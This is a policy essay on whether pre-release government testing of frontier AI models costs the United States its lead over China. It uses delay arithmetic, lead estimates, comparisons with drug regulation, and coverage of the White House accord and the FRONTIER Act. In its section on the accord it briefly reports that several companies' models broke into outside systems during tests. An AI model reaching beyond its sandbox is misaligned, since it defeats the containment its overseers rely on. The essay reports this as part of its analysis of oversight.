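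Customers might also move to foreign or open-weight models. They might stay there after the delay ends, because a business that has rebuilt its software around another model has little reason to switch back. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* advised other countries to make sure their businesses can easily switch to non-American models running in non-American data centers. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's, thought passing models through a spy agency could undermine trust in them in Europe and elsewhere. But Axios listed regulatory uncertainty as only one of three reasons for businesses' growing interest in open-weight models. The other two, cost and the wish for more control, would remain if the government stopped testing.

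### The arithmetic of a delay

A simple hypothetical example shows when a delay does lasting damage. Suppose an American developer finishes a new model every six months, and a Chinese developer releases an equally capable one seven months after each is finished. Each American model waits one month for review before release, while work on the next one continues.

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
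|---|---|---|---|
| American developer finishes the model | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
| Americans release it after a 30-day review | Month 1 | Month 7 | Month 13 |
| Chinese developer releases an equal model | Month 7 | Month 13 | Month 19 |
| Lead as the public sees it | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

The public lead falls once, from L to L − d. The loss does not grow with each release, because the American developer still finishes every model on its old schedule. If L is seven months, a 30-day review leaves a lead of six months and a 90-day review leaves four.

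When the government restricted GPT-5.6 in June, some observers expected the losses to grow. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* (2026), Mowshowitz quoted one prediction that if every American release became slow and staggered, Chinese developers would "start closing that gap immediately". He disagreed, arguing that the policy slowed the release of models but not their development, so it would not do cumulative damage. He put the American lead at about nine months and thought that two-month delays would cut it to seven, which "still seems like enough", but he worried about much longer delays.

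Only the time a review adds to a developer's own preparations counts towards d. Mowshowitz called the first few weeks "mostly 'free'" for this reason. If a company needs three weeks of final checks anyway and can run them during a 30-day review, the review adds only nine days, and a seven-month lead falls to about 6.7 months. The partner stage adds to the delay because it comes after the government's 30 days. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. If a preview of that length followed a full 30-day review, the total would be 43 days, and the public lead would fall to about 5.6 months.

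#### When the losses add up

Losses accumulate if a developer's own researchers can't use the new model during the review. AI companies use their models to write code and run experiments, so a better model speeds up work on its successor. It is unclear from the Axios report on the federal framework whether developers' staff face this restriction.

Let s be how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the one before it. During a review of d months, the researchers have to keep using the older model. With the new one, they would have done the same work in d/s months, so the review sets them back by

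loss per cycle = d − d/s = d(1 − 1/s)

With d = 1 and s = 1.2, the loss is 1 − 1/1.2, or about 0.17 months, which is five days. It carries over to every later model, and the next review adds to it. By the nth release, the public lead is

L − d − (n − 1) × d(1 − 1/s)

The table gives the results for a lead that starts at seven months. A negative number means that the Chinese developer is ahead.

| Research speedup from each new model (s) | Loss per cycle, 30-day review | Lead at fifth release, 30-day review | Loss per cycle, 90-day review | Lead at fifth release, 90-day review |
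|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.05 months | 5.8 months | 0.14 months | 3.4 months |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 5.3 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 4.7 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 1.50 | −2.0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 2.25 | −5.0 |

A 30-day review leaves some of the lead after five releases in every row, while a 90-day review uses up the whole lead once s reaches 1.5. The loss per cycle is always less than d, however large s becomes, because a developer can't lose more time than the review takes.

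Nobody has published a good estimate of s. The nearest figures are in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, estimated in mid-2026 that AI doubled the speed of coding. A study by METR, which measures AI capabilities, had found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The average in an April survey of Anthropic's staff was four times. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated 1.7 times for AI research labor as a whole.

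These estimates compare working with AI to working without it, whereas s compares a new model with its predecessor, so s should normally be smaller. If one new model raised the speed of research from 1.7 to 2 times the unaided pace, s would be 2/1.7, or about 1.18. Faster coding also doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. But officials most want to review the models with unusually large gains, and these may also have an unusually large s. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking, for example, came from general improvements in coding and reasoning.

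#### What the model leaves out

The calculation assumes that Chinese developers' schedules don't depend on American releases. Some of them use distillation to copy American models, which they can't start until a model is released, so a delay holds them back too. If a developer relied entirely on copying, the review would not reduce the lead over it at all. The Economist thought that limits on distillation and a shortage of chips would slow Chinese laboratories by "months, or a year at most", which suggests that copying matters but isn't their only way of catching up.

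A single L also leaves out differences between skills. Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at front-end coding but remained well behind them at hacking, so a country can have a long lead in one skill and none in another.

The formula also leaves out money. If lower revenue means fewer chips for the next model, the losses can build up even when researchers keep full access. The formula assumes that officials finish each review before the next model is ready. Mowshowitz called 90 days "more than an entire product cycle", and at that pace the reviews would overlap and the 90-day columns would no longer be reliable. The formula can't be applied to an open-ended hold, which Chilson feared, because such a hold has no fixed d.

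### How testing could protect a lead

Supporters of testing can accept this arithmetic and still argue that a country is more likely to lose its lead through a disaster than through a series of short delays. A model that helped criminals shut down banks or hospitals would directly damage the economy and could turn the public and foreign customers against American AI.

Early access reduces that risk if defenders use it to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same model. In *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Mowshowitz wrote that "we desperately need defenders to have a head start". Opponents dispute this part of the argument least. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* called early access for defenders reasonable, and Sacks told Fox Business that Mythos was "at the level of a cyber weapon". The test can also be fairly narrow, since Just Security noted that people argue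 less about how to measure hacking skill than about whether a model could help build a biological weapon.

The 30 days of early access could help defenders more than they do under the order. According to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, they are meant to let officials find and address cyber threats. Ball asked "what, exactly, is the intelligence community going to do in 30 days", though he didn't oppose early access itself. He and Frazier had proposed giving CAISI models with new capabilities a few weeks before release, according to the James Madison Institute.

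Officials can use the time to repair government systems, but a software company can't use the model to find flaws in its own products until the partner stage begins. Mowshowitz pointed out that this could shut out the security teams at Google and Microsoft. In Project Glasswing, maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. If a model went to its partners on day 31 and to the public a week later, many patches would come after the public release. Giving officials and partners access on the same day would give partners a much longer head start without delaying the release further.

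A country could lose its lead faster through theft than through any review, because someone who steals a model's weights has the same model immediately. Testing could help prevent theft by showing officials which models most need protection and by getting flaws in developers' networks fixed. But the risk of theft is a fairly weak argument for this particular review, because the order does not address the theft of weights, as Mowshowitz also noted, and a review may create another copy to steal. The framework's reported requirements for secure storage and access logs would limit that new risk but would not protect the original.

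Testing may also increase trust. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that large companies and operators of critical infrastructure might hesitate to use the latest models if they can't tell how risky the models are. A credible test could reassure them, so a country might adopt AI faster even though each model arrived a little later. The current review is poorly suited to building trust because the government doesn't publish its standard or its results. Hammond's concern about spy agencies suggests the review could even reduce trust abroad.

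A major attack could also lead to much harsher rules, as Frazier and Rozenshtein warned. The Economist noted that the United States founded the Federal Reserve after the Panic of 1907 and the Securities and Exchange Commission during the Great Depression. If a law passed hastily after an attack delayed the release of every new model by six months, a seven-month lead would shrink to one month.

Voters might well support such a law. Kahn reported that in a May poll of Republican voters, 79% favored government tests before release and 87% favored letting the government block models that threaten national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, commissioned or ran the poll, so its wording may have encouraged agreement. But the argument holds only if the review would prevent the disaster. If criminals carried out an attack with an open-weight Chinese model, American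 developers could face a harsh new law even though no review of their own models would have stopped the attack.

#### How much protection would be enough

The two arguments can be put on the same scale. Suppose a disaster would wipe out the whole lead, with a probability of p without testing and q with it. Testing increases the expected lead if

(L − d)(1 − q) > L(1 − p)

Take a seven-month lead and an invented 20% chance of disaster without testing. The expected lead is then 7 × 0.8, or 5.6 months.

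| Delay that testing adds | Lead if no disaster happens | Chance of disaster must fall from 20% to below |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 6.7 months | 16% |
| 30 days | 6 months | 7% |
| 90 days | 4 months | No reduction is enough |

A review that mostly overlaps with the developer's own checks has to prevent only a small part of the risk to save as much of the lead as it loses. A review that adds a full month has to prevent about two-thirds of the risk, which is a lot to expect from a test that covers only hacking and only some developers. Even a perfect 90-day review would lose more of the lead than it saved. These results count only the effect on the lead. A government might accept a shorter lead to protect hospitals from attack, and testing would be easier to justify if the chance of disaster were higher.

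### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence could answer, at least in part:

| Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| How much of a review overlaps with checks the developer would do anyway? | The dates on which developers finished each model, submitted it, got it back and released it |
| Can a developer's staff use the model during review? | The text of the federal framework |
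| How much does each new model speed up research on the next? | Experiments in which similar teams do the same work with the old and new models |
| How much do Chinese developers depend on released American models? | Whether their progress slows when American releases are late or distillation gets harder |
| Do customers who switch because of a delay come back? | Sales and usage before and after the June restrictions |
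| Does early access prevent attacks? | The number of serious flaws that defenders patch before release, and how often attackers exploit the rest |
| Would a disaster lead to a harsher law, and could American testing have prevented it? | Past disasters in other industries, and the origin of the models that attackers use |

Developers and the government could settle the first two questions quickly by publishing evidence they already hold. The last question is the hardest, because examples of regulators created after disasters, such as the Federal Reserve, leave out the disasters that did not lead to new regulators.

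Some objections would remain even if a review took no time, because they are objections to giving officials the power to review models before release. Castro compared AI models to publishing and speech, which generally do not need prior government approval in the United States. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* went further, suggesting that a drug-style approval process could violate the First Amendment.

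## What the evidence says about the cost of testing

Estimates of the American lead published in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to about eight months. A 30-day review could therefore use up anywhere from about an eighth of the lead to more than all of it, depending on which estimate is right.

### How long the lead is

Epoch AI, a research group, has the longest series of measurements. It combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

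In May 2026, US government testers put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking and compares open-weight models with closed ones, but both open models it tested were Chinese. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

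Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Until that week, US policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the US led China by six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). After the announcement, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, declared that China had caught up, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks. The newsletter Interconnects suggested three to five months. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) put the gap in hacking at six months, citing the joint British and American assessment. That assessment does not state a figure in months, so McGuire was probably reading its trend chart. The most detailed public analysis, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), got two very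 different answers from two indexes.

| Source | Chinese model | Months behind | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best at each date, 2023–2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) | General ability |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | Five fields, including hacking |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 | Hacking |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 | Artificial Analysis index |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 | Epoch's index |
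| Interconnects | Kimi K3 | 3 to 5 | The writer's judgment |
| CFR | Kimi K3 | About 6 | Hacking |
| Flanders-China | Kimi K3 | A couple of weeks | Fedasiuk's judgment |

#### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly, then found much larger gaps on tests that DeepSeek had not reported:

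| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% | 6 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% | 7 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 79% | 33 |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench, private) | 44% | 78% | 34 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 32% | 71% | 39 |

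Both models score near the maximum on the mathematics test, so it can't show which is better. The abstract puzzles and PortBench use questions that developers have had little or no chance to train on. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes its estimate more believable than DeepSeek's. But CAISI has an interest in the answer. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates".

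The two results for Kimi K3 have a similar explanation. Scaling01 pointed out that short coding problems and agentic tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot's models are good at both. On Epoch's harder mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Scaling01's figure on Epoch's index is a preliminary estimate from the benchmarks available in the first days after the announcement.

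A lead in months can also be measured backward or forward. Most estimates measure how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese one is now. A review shortens the forward-looking lead, which is the time before a Chinese model matches the reviewed one. Scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, would each take almost nine months from April 2026 to match Claude Mythos Preview, with a range of roughly six and a half to 12 and a half months. This forecast extends trend lines, so it is much less certain than the backward-looking figure, but it suggests that the usual estimates understate how long an unusually strong model would stay ahead.

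News reports often give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage, which gives little indication of how far behind Chinese models are in time. Stanford University's AI Index found a 2.7% difference between the top models from each country, Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. Bloomberg Intelligence, using another ranking, found 9% in May and 6% in June, down from a range of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. These figures come from different tests with different ceilings, so the difference between the April and May figures does not mean the gap tripled.

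Even on a single scale, a gap in points is hard to convert into months. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington policy group SCSP, gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 163 on Epoch AI's index and Kimi K3 a score of 158. Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate five points equals about 4.3 months. But Epoch AI also reported that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of eight points, or four months, since January 2026. That implies a faster rate of about 24 points a year, at which five points would equal only two and a half months.

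All these measurements start from release dates. In eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI (the Chinese name of Z.ai), said the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies have models they have not released. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Scaling01 suspected that legal uncertainty was making American developers hold back their best models in July, and that this was why Kimi K3 looked so close. If so, policy was already shortening the American lead in released models. But scaling01 had no direct evidence, and OpenAI attributed Astra's delay to its own safety work.

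The best reading of the July evidence seems to be a backward gap of four to six months in general ability, and a forward gap of perhaps nine months for the strongest American model. Thirty days would then be between a ninth and a quarter of the lead. In Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile", a fair description. The July estimates predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the gap may have changed.

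### China's own checks before launch

Chinese companies also have to follow AI rules, which are stricter than the US ones in one respect because they are compulsory. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Before a company offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, it must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. This requirement covers most public chatbots.

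China's cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, set out the test in February 2024 in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. It lists 31 risks, from undermining state power to discrimination and leaks of personal information. The developer has to prepare three banks of questions:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
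| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last bank includes harmless questions about China's political system, history and culture, so that a developer cannot pass with a model that refuses to discuss anything about the country. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 kept the same general approach.

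The regulator publishes the date each service completed its filing but not the date the company applied, so outsiders can't calculate the average wait. Individual cases suggest that it takes months. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public five and a half months later, on 31 August, though the rules did not exist for most of that time. In 2024 an employee of a Hangzhou AI company told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the process had taken months.

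The CAC counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them from that year. By November 2025 the total had passed 600. The 2024 filings averaged about 20 a month, ten times the rate at which American developers were releasing frontier models in 2026. Most of the Chinese services are far from the frontier, and checking whether a chatbot avoids forbidden topics takes less skill than checking whether it can break into a network. But the filings show that a government can run compulsory checks on a large scale while its developers are catching up.

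Chinese companies would also have to wait, but it is less clear that their wait would offset that of American companies.

The Chinese test mainly covers content. The 2024 document tells developers to watch for long-term dangers such as malware and biological weapons, but its pass marks don't measure hacking ability. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks, a finding that would have been relevant to an American-style review.

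The Measures also exempt services that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. A developer can use a new model for its own research, and apparently sell it abroad, before the filing is complete. How the Measures apply to open weights is less clear, because posting a file is not obviously the same as providing a service. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and released the weights worldwide later that month. A company with an approved chatbot may not have to repeat the full process each time it improves the underlying model. It is unknown how much the filing has delayed any particular Chinese frontier release.

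The filing therefore delays Chinese companies most in their home market, while the American review delays American companies everywhere. David Sacks cares a good deal about competition for foreign customers, and there the Chinese rule does little to offset the American delay.

### What the testing itself costs

Running a model through a set of tests is cheap by industry standards. According to UK AISI, one 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so ten attempts cost about $850. On short hacking tasks that it solved reliably, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task. If every attempt cost that much, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $5,300. Harder tasks cost more and newer models use larger budgets, but using the model would still cost thousands of dollars, or perhaps tens of thousands.

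Training a frontier model costs thousands of times as much as testing it. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train, counting energy and the depreciation of chips and other hardware. It found that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027.

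Staff are the larger expense, because people have to build the simulated networks, read the transcripts and debate the results. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. If developers had to cover a $10 million annual budget and the testers reviewed ten models a year, each review would cost $1 million, or 0.1% of the cost of a $1 billion training run.

The published estimates of compliance costs are for rules other than testing requirements. The Commerce Department estimated that Biden's proposed reporting rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is about $67,000 a year for each of 15 companies. For the European Union's AI Act, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. Their forecasts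 were for makers of high-risk products such as hiring software, not for frontier developers. A cost of €330,000 would matter to a start-up but not to a company spending $1 billion on a training run.

None of these figures includes the cost of launching late, which is probably the largest cost. Dean Ball's argument that developers recover their costs in the first few months is plausible, but no developer has published the revenue it lost to a review. Customers keep paying for the old model during a delay, so the loss is what the new model would have sold in the missed month minus what the old one sold, plus the profit from any customers who leave for good. OpenAI and Anthropic could estimate this from their own accounts for June and July.

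### Reviews in other industries

Economists have studied drug approval more than any other kind of review before sale, and the best-known result suggests that stricter requirements reduce the number of new drugs. In 1962 Congress began requiring drug companies to prove that a new medicine was effective as well as safe. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, used the size of the drug market to predict that about 40 new medicines a year would have appeared without the law. The actual number after 1962 was about 16 a year.

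Other things changed at the same time, including attitudes to risk after thalidomide caused birth defects, so Peltzman's method could overstate the law's effect. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) used Britain as a comparison because it had not adopted the same requirement. The productivity of drug research fell in both countries, but it fell further in the United States. This suggests that regulation had a real effect, but a smaller one than Peltzman found.

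Little of this applies to a 30-day review. The 1962 law made companies run long trials in patients and let the FDA refuse approval, while Executive Order 14409 does neither. Peltzman's result is evidence about a compulsory "FDA for AI", which critics feared but Trump did not order.

Studies of faster and slower reviews are more relevant. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees in return for meeting deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimates that the quicker reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life because patients got good drugs earlier. Even if the extra speed was to blame for every drug that later proved unsafe, those drugs took at most about 56,000 years of life. On this evidence, delay does a lot of harm. But the study measures that harm in patients' lives, and nobody knows how much users would gain from getting a better AI model a month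 earlier.

Review deadlines can also lead to unsafe approvals. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved just before the FDA's deadline with drugs approved at other times, and found that the first group was several times more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. Such withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is imprecise, and FDA staff disputed some of the data. Still, a fixed 30-day window for testing AI models could easily have the same effect, because a team that runs out of time may approve a model before it has finished testing.

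The most applicable study may be one on medical devices. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Stern compared the first device of each new kind with later ones. The first took about 34% (7.2 months) longer to approve, apparently because regulators did not yet know what to test. The first model with a new hacking ability is in a similar position. If NSA testers need longer with it than with its imitators, the review will delay the leading company most. The order's 30-day limit caps that delay, but it does not apply to the decision on whether a model is covered.

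Reviews can also be worth the delay they cause. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) compared Europe, which let heart stents onto the market early, with the United States, which required larger trials first. They concluded that the American requirement was about right and that Europe would have gained from more testing, because doctors there had to learn which stents were good by using them. This is the best evidence for the argument that testing speeds adoption by building trust. That argument depends on doctors seeing the trial results, and the American government does not publish its findings on AI models.

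*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps and found that, after the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps on Google Play disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. These effects are alarming, but most of the apps came from small developers facing a permanent legal duty with large fines, whereas frontier developers are few and rich, and the review is voluntary. The study therefore gives more reason to worry about extending the review to small companies than about the present scheme.

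No comparable study exists for AI. The order is six months old, the government has not published a list of reviewed models, and there is no obvious group of similar models that were not reviewed.

### Chips, copying and a month's delay

Computing power probably matters more to the American lead in AI than any review does. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. American export controls on advanced chips are part of the reason. China makes its own chips, but *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that major bottlenecks remained even as the hardware improved.

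A rough calculation puts computing power and time on the same scale. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A developer with a tenth of the computing power would then have to wait for

log<sub>2</sub>(10) × 8 ≈ 27 months

of better methods to make up the difference. By the same conversion, one month is worth 2<sup>1/8</sup>, or about 9% more computing power. The halving time is uncertain, and a company's total spending on computation is not the same as the size of its largest training run. But for a 30-day delay to matter as much as the shortage of chips, the numbers would have to be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

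Chinese developers were an average of seven months behind rather than 27, so they have made up most of the shortage somehow. One way is to train on a stronger model's answers, which Epoch thought might save several times the computation, though probably not ten times. This copying works, but a much smaller model can't reproduce all of the stronger model's abilities. In one experiment, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers scored 62% on a hard science test, compared with 72% for R1 itself. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained the same way scored 34%.

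Anthropic says its models are being copied on an industrial scale. By SCSP's tally, the company has disclosed at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to four Chinese companies. It attributed 28.8 million of those exchanges, made in about six weeks, to Alibaba and its affiliates. These are one company's allegations against its competitors, and the number of exchanges does not show how much they improved the Chinese models. SCSP concedes that benchmark results can't show whether a model's performance comes from copying or from good Chinese engineering. The Decoder argued that Kimi K3's weak hacking scores fit the White House's accusation that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's model. That is possible, since Anthropic's safeguards block many answers about hacking, so a copier would not have received them. The scores would also fit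 if Moonshot had simply worked harder on web design.

A review also delays companies that copy the model, perhaps by nearly as long as the review lasts. Anthropic reported that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Epoch noted that developers could make copying harder by limiting their best models to selected customers, as the order's partner stage temporarily does. Nobody has measured whether Chinese progress slowed after the June restrictions, and 13 or 18 days is probably too short to have a measurable effect.

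| Influence on the lead | Rough size | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Government review | 1 month, plus any time for designation and partners | The order's limit; actual delays unmeasured |
| Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview before announcing it | 6 weeks | Dates |
| Swings in the lead from 2023 to 2025 | Between 4 and 14 months | Measured on Epoch's index |
| Tighter chip controls and action against copying | Chinese models up to 9 months behind | Forecast |
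| A tenfold shortage of computing power | 27 months if nothing offset it | Calculation |

Ahmed (2026) makes this forecast in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November. Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. A week before Kimi K3 appeared, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Moonshot then came close to the frontier with K3, and The Decoder noted that the company had only about 300 employees. Epoch guessed in April that export controls would keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years, but by July it had narrowed on most measures.

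The rows of the table are also not quite comparable, because a chip shortage slows the development of every later model, while a review mostly postpones a release. A government trying to protect the lead could therefore offset a month of review by enforcing chip controls a little better, provided that developers' own researchers can keep using the model during testing.

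## Company audits, a civilian tester and mandatory testing

There are several alternatives to a voluntary review led by security agencies. Companies could test their own models and hire outsiders to check the work, as six of them promised Trump in September 2026. Congress could have a civilian department license private inspectors, as the proposed FRONTIER Act would, or it could make government testing compulsory. The European Union already has compulsory rules that rely mostly on companies' own tests.

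| Arrangement | Who tests | What they check | Who sees the results | Who can stop a release | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | Hacking ability | The agencies, and the developer "as appropriate" | The developer | Up to 30 days, plus designation |
| White House accord | The developer and an auditor it hires | The developer's safety controls | The developer's staff and board | The developer | None required |
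| FRONTIER Act | The developer; a licensed verifier checks the largest ones | Catastrophic risks and the plans for handling them | The Commerce Department; the public gets an edited version | The developer; the commerce secretary in an emergency | None for a normal release |
| Energy Department testing bill | The Energy Department | How well the model withstands attack | The department and the developer | The law bars developers that don't take part | As long as the tests take |
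| EU AI Act | The developer; the European Commission can also test | "Systemic" risks | The Commission | The developer; the Commission | None for a normal release |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The accord has four layers, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

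1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

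The wording about unintended hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The outside auditor's job is to check the controls, not to test the model. An auditor could confirm that a company measures every model's hacking ability without also measuring it themselves. The word "evaluator" could allow direct tests, but the accord does not require them.

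The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

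These commitments are fairly weak. The companies have to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but Stan noted that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The board committee only has to "aim" to meet. A company that misses a date faces no penalty, and although Trump has called the accord "morally binding", nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord leaves the June order in place but covers a different problem. Under the order, the government measures a model's hacking ability once, before outside partners get the model, while the accord has companies check whether they can keep their models under control from training until after release. A model could pass one check and fail the other. The models that broke into outside systems in the summer often used simple methods, so their behavior was a bigger problem than their skill.

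The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that carries out the accord. In October it told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The June order does not ask them to do so.

#### Can companies police themselves?

The main objection is that the company chooses the auditor, pays the auditor and decides what to do about the findings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report, published the day the accord was signed, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI's staff noticed the danger, but executives failed to act on their warnings. The accord tries to address this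 problem by having auditors report directly to the board committee. That should help, though directors also have to think about revenue and competitors.

Companies can reply that they know their models best and can find problems months before any government tester sees the model. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests is good evidence for this, but the choice was OpenAI's alone. A company with lower standards, or one that urgently needed revenue, could have released the same model, and outsiders might never have learned about the test results.

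Independent auditors may also be hard to find. Few firms can evaluate a frontier model, and some of them already work for developers. Nolan reported that Meta's model got onto the internet because Irregular, the firm running the test, made a mistake. An auditor that also runs a company's tests would be checking its own work.

The signatories disagree on how much the accord settles. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. The text fits Amodei's view a little better, because it leaves open that Congress or regulators might eventually turn the commitments into binding rules.

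### Licensed inspectors under the Commerce Department

The most developed proposal for civilian oversight is the FRONTIER Act. It grew out of a June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have written CAISI into law and had it certify private inspectors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the draft. On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more members from each party.

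The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make a new under secretary of commerce for AI security responsible for oversight, and it does not mention CAISI. Trahan argues that a civilian agency should oversee frontier AI, but the bill would not require that agency to test any models itself. Developers would do the testing, and private inspectors, called independent verification organizations, would check the largest developers.

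The duties depend on a developer's size, measured over the previous three years. Each level adds to the one above it:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
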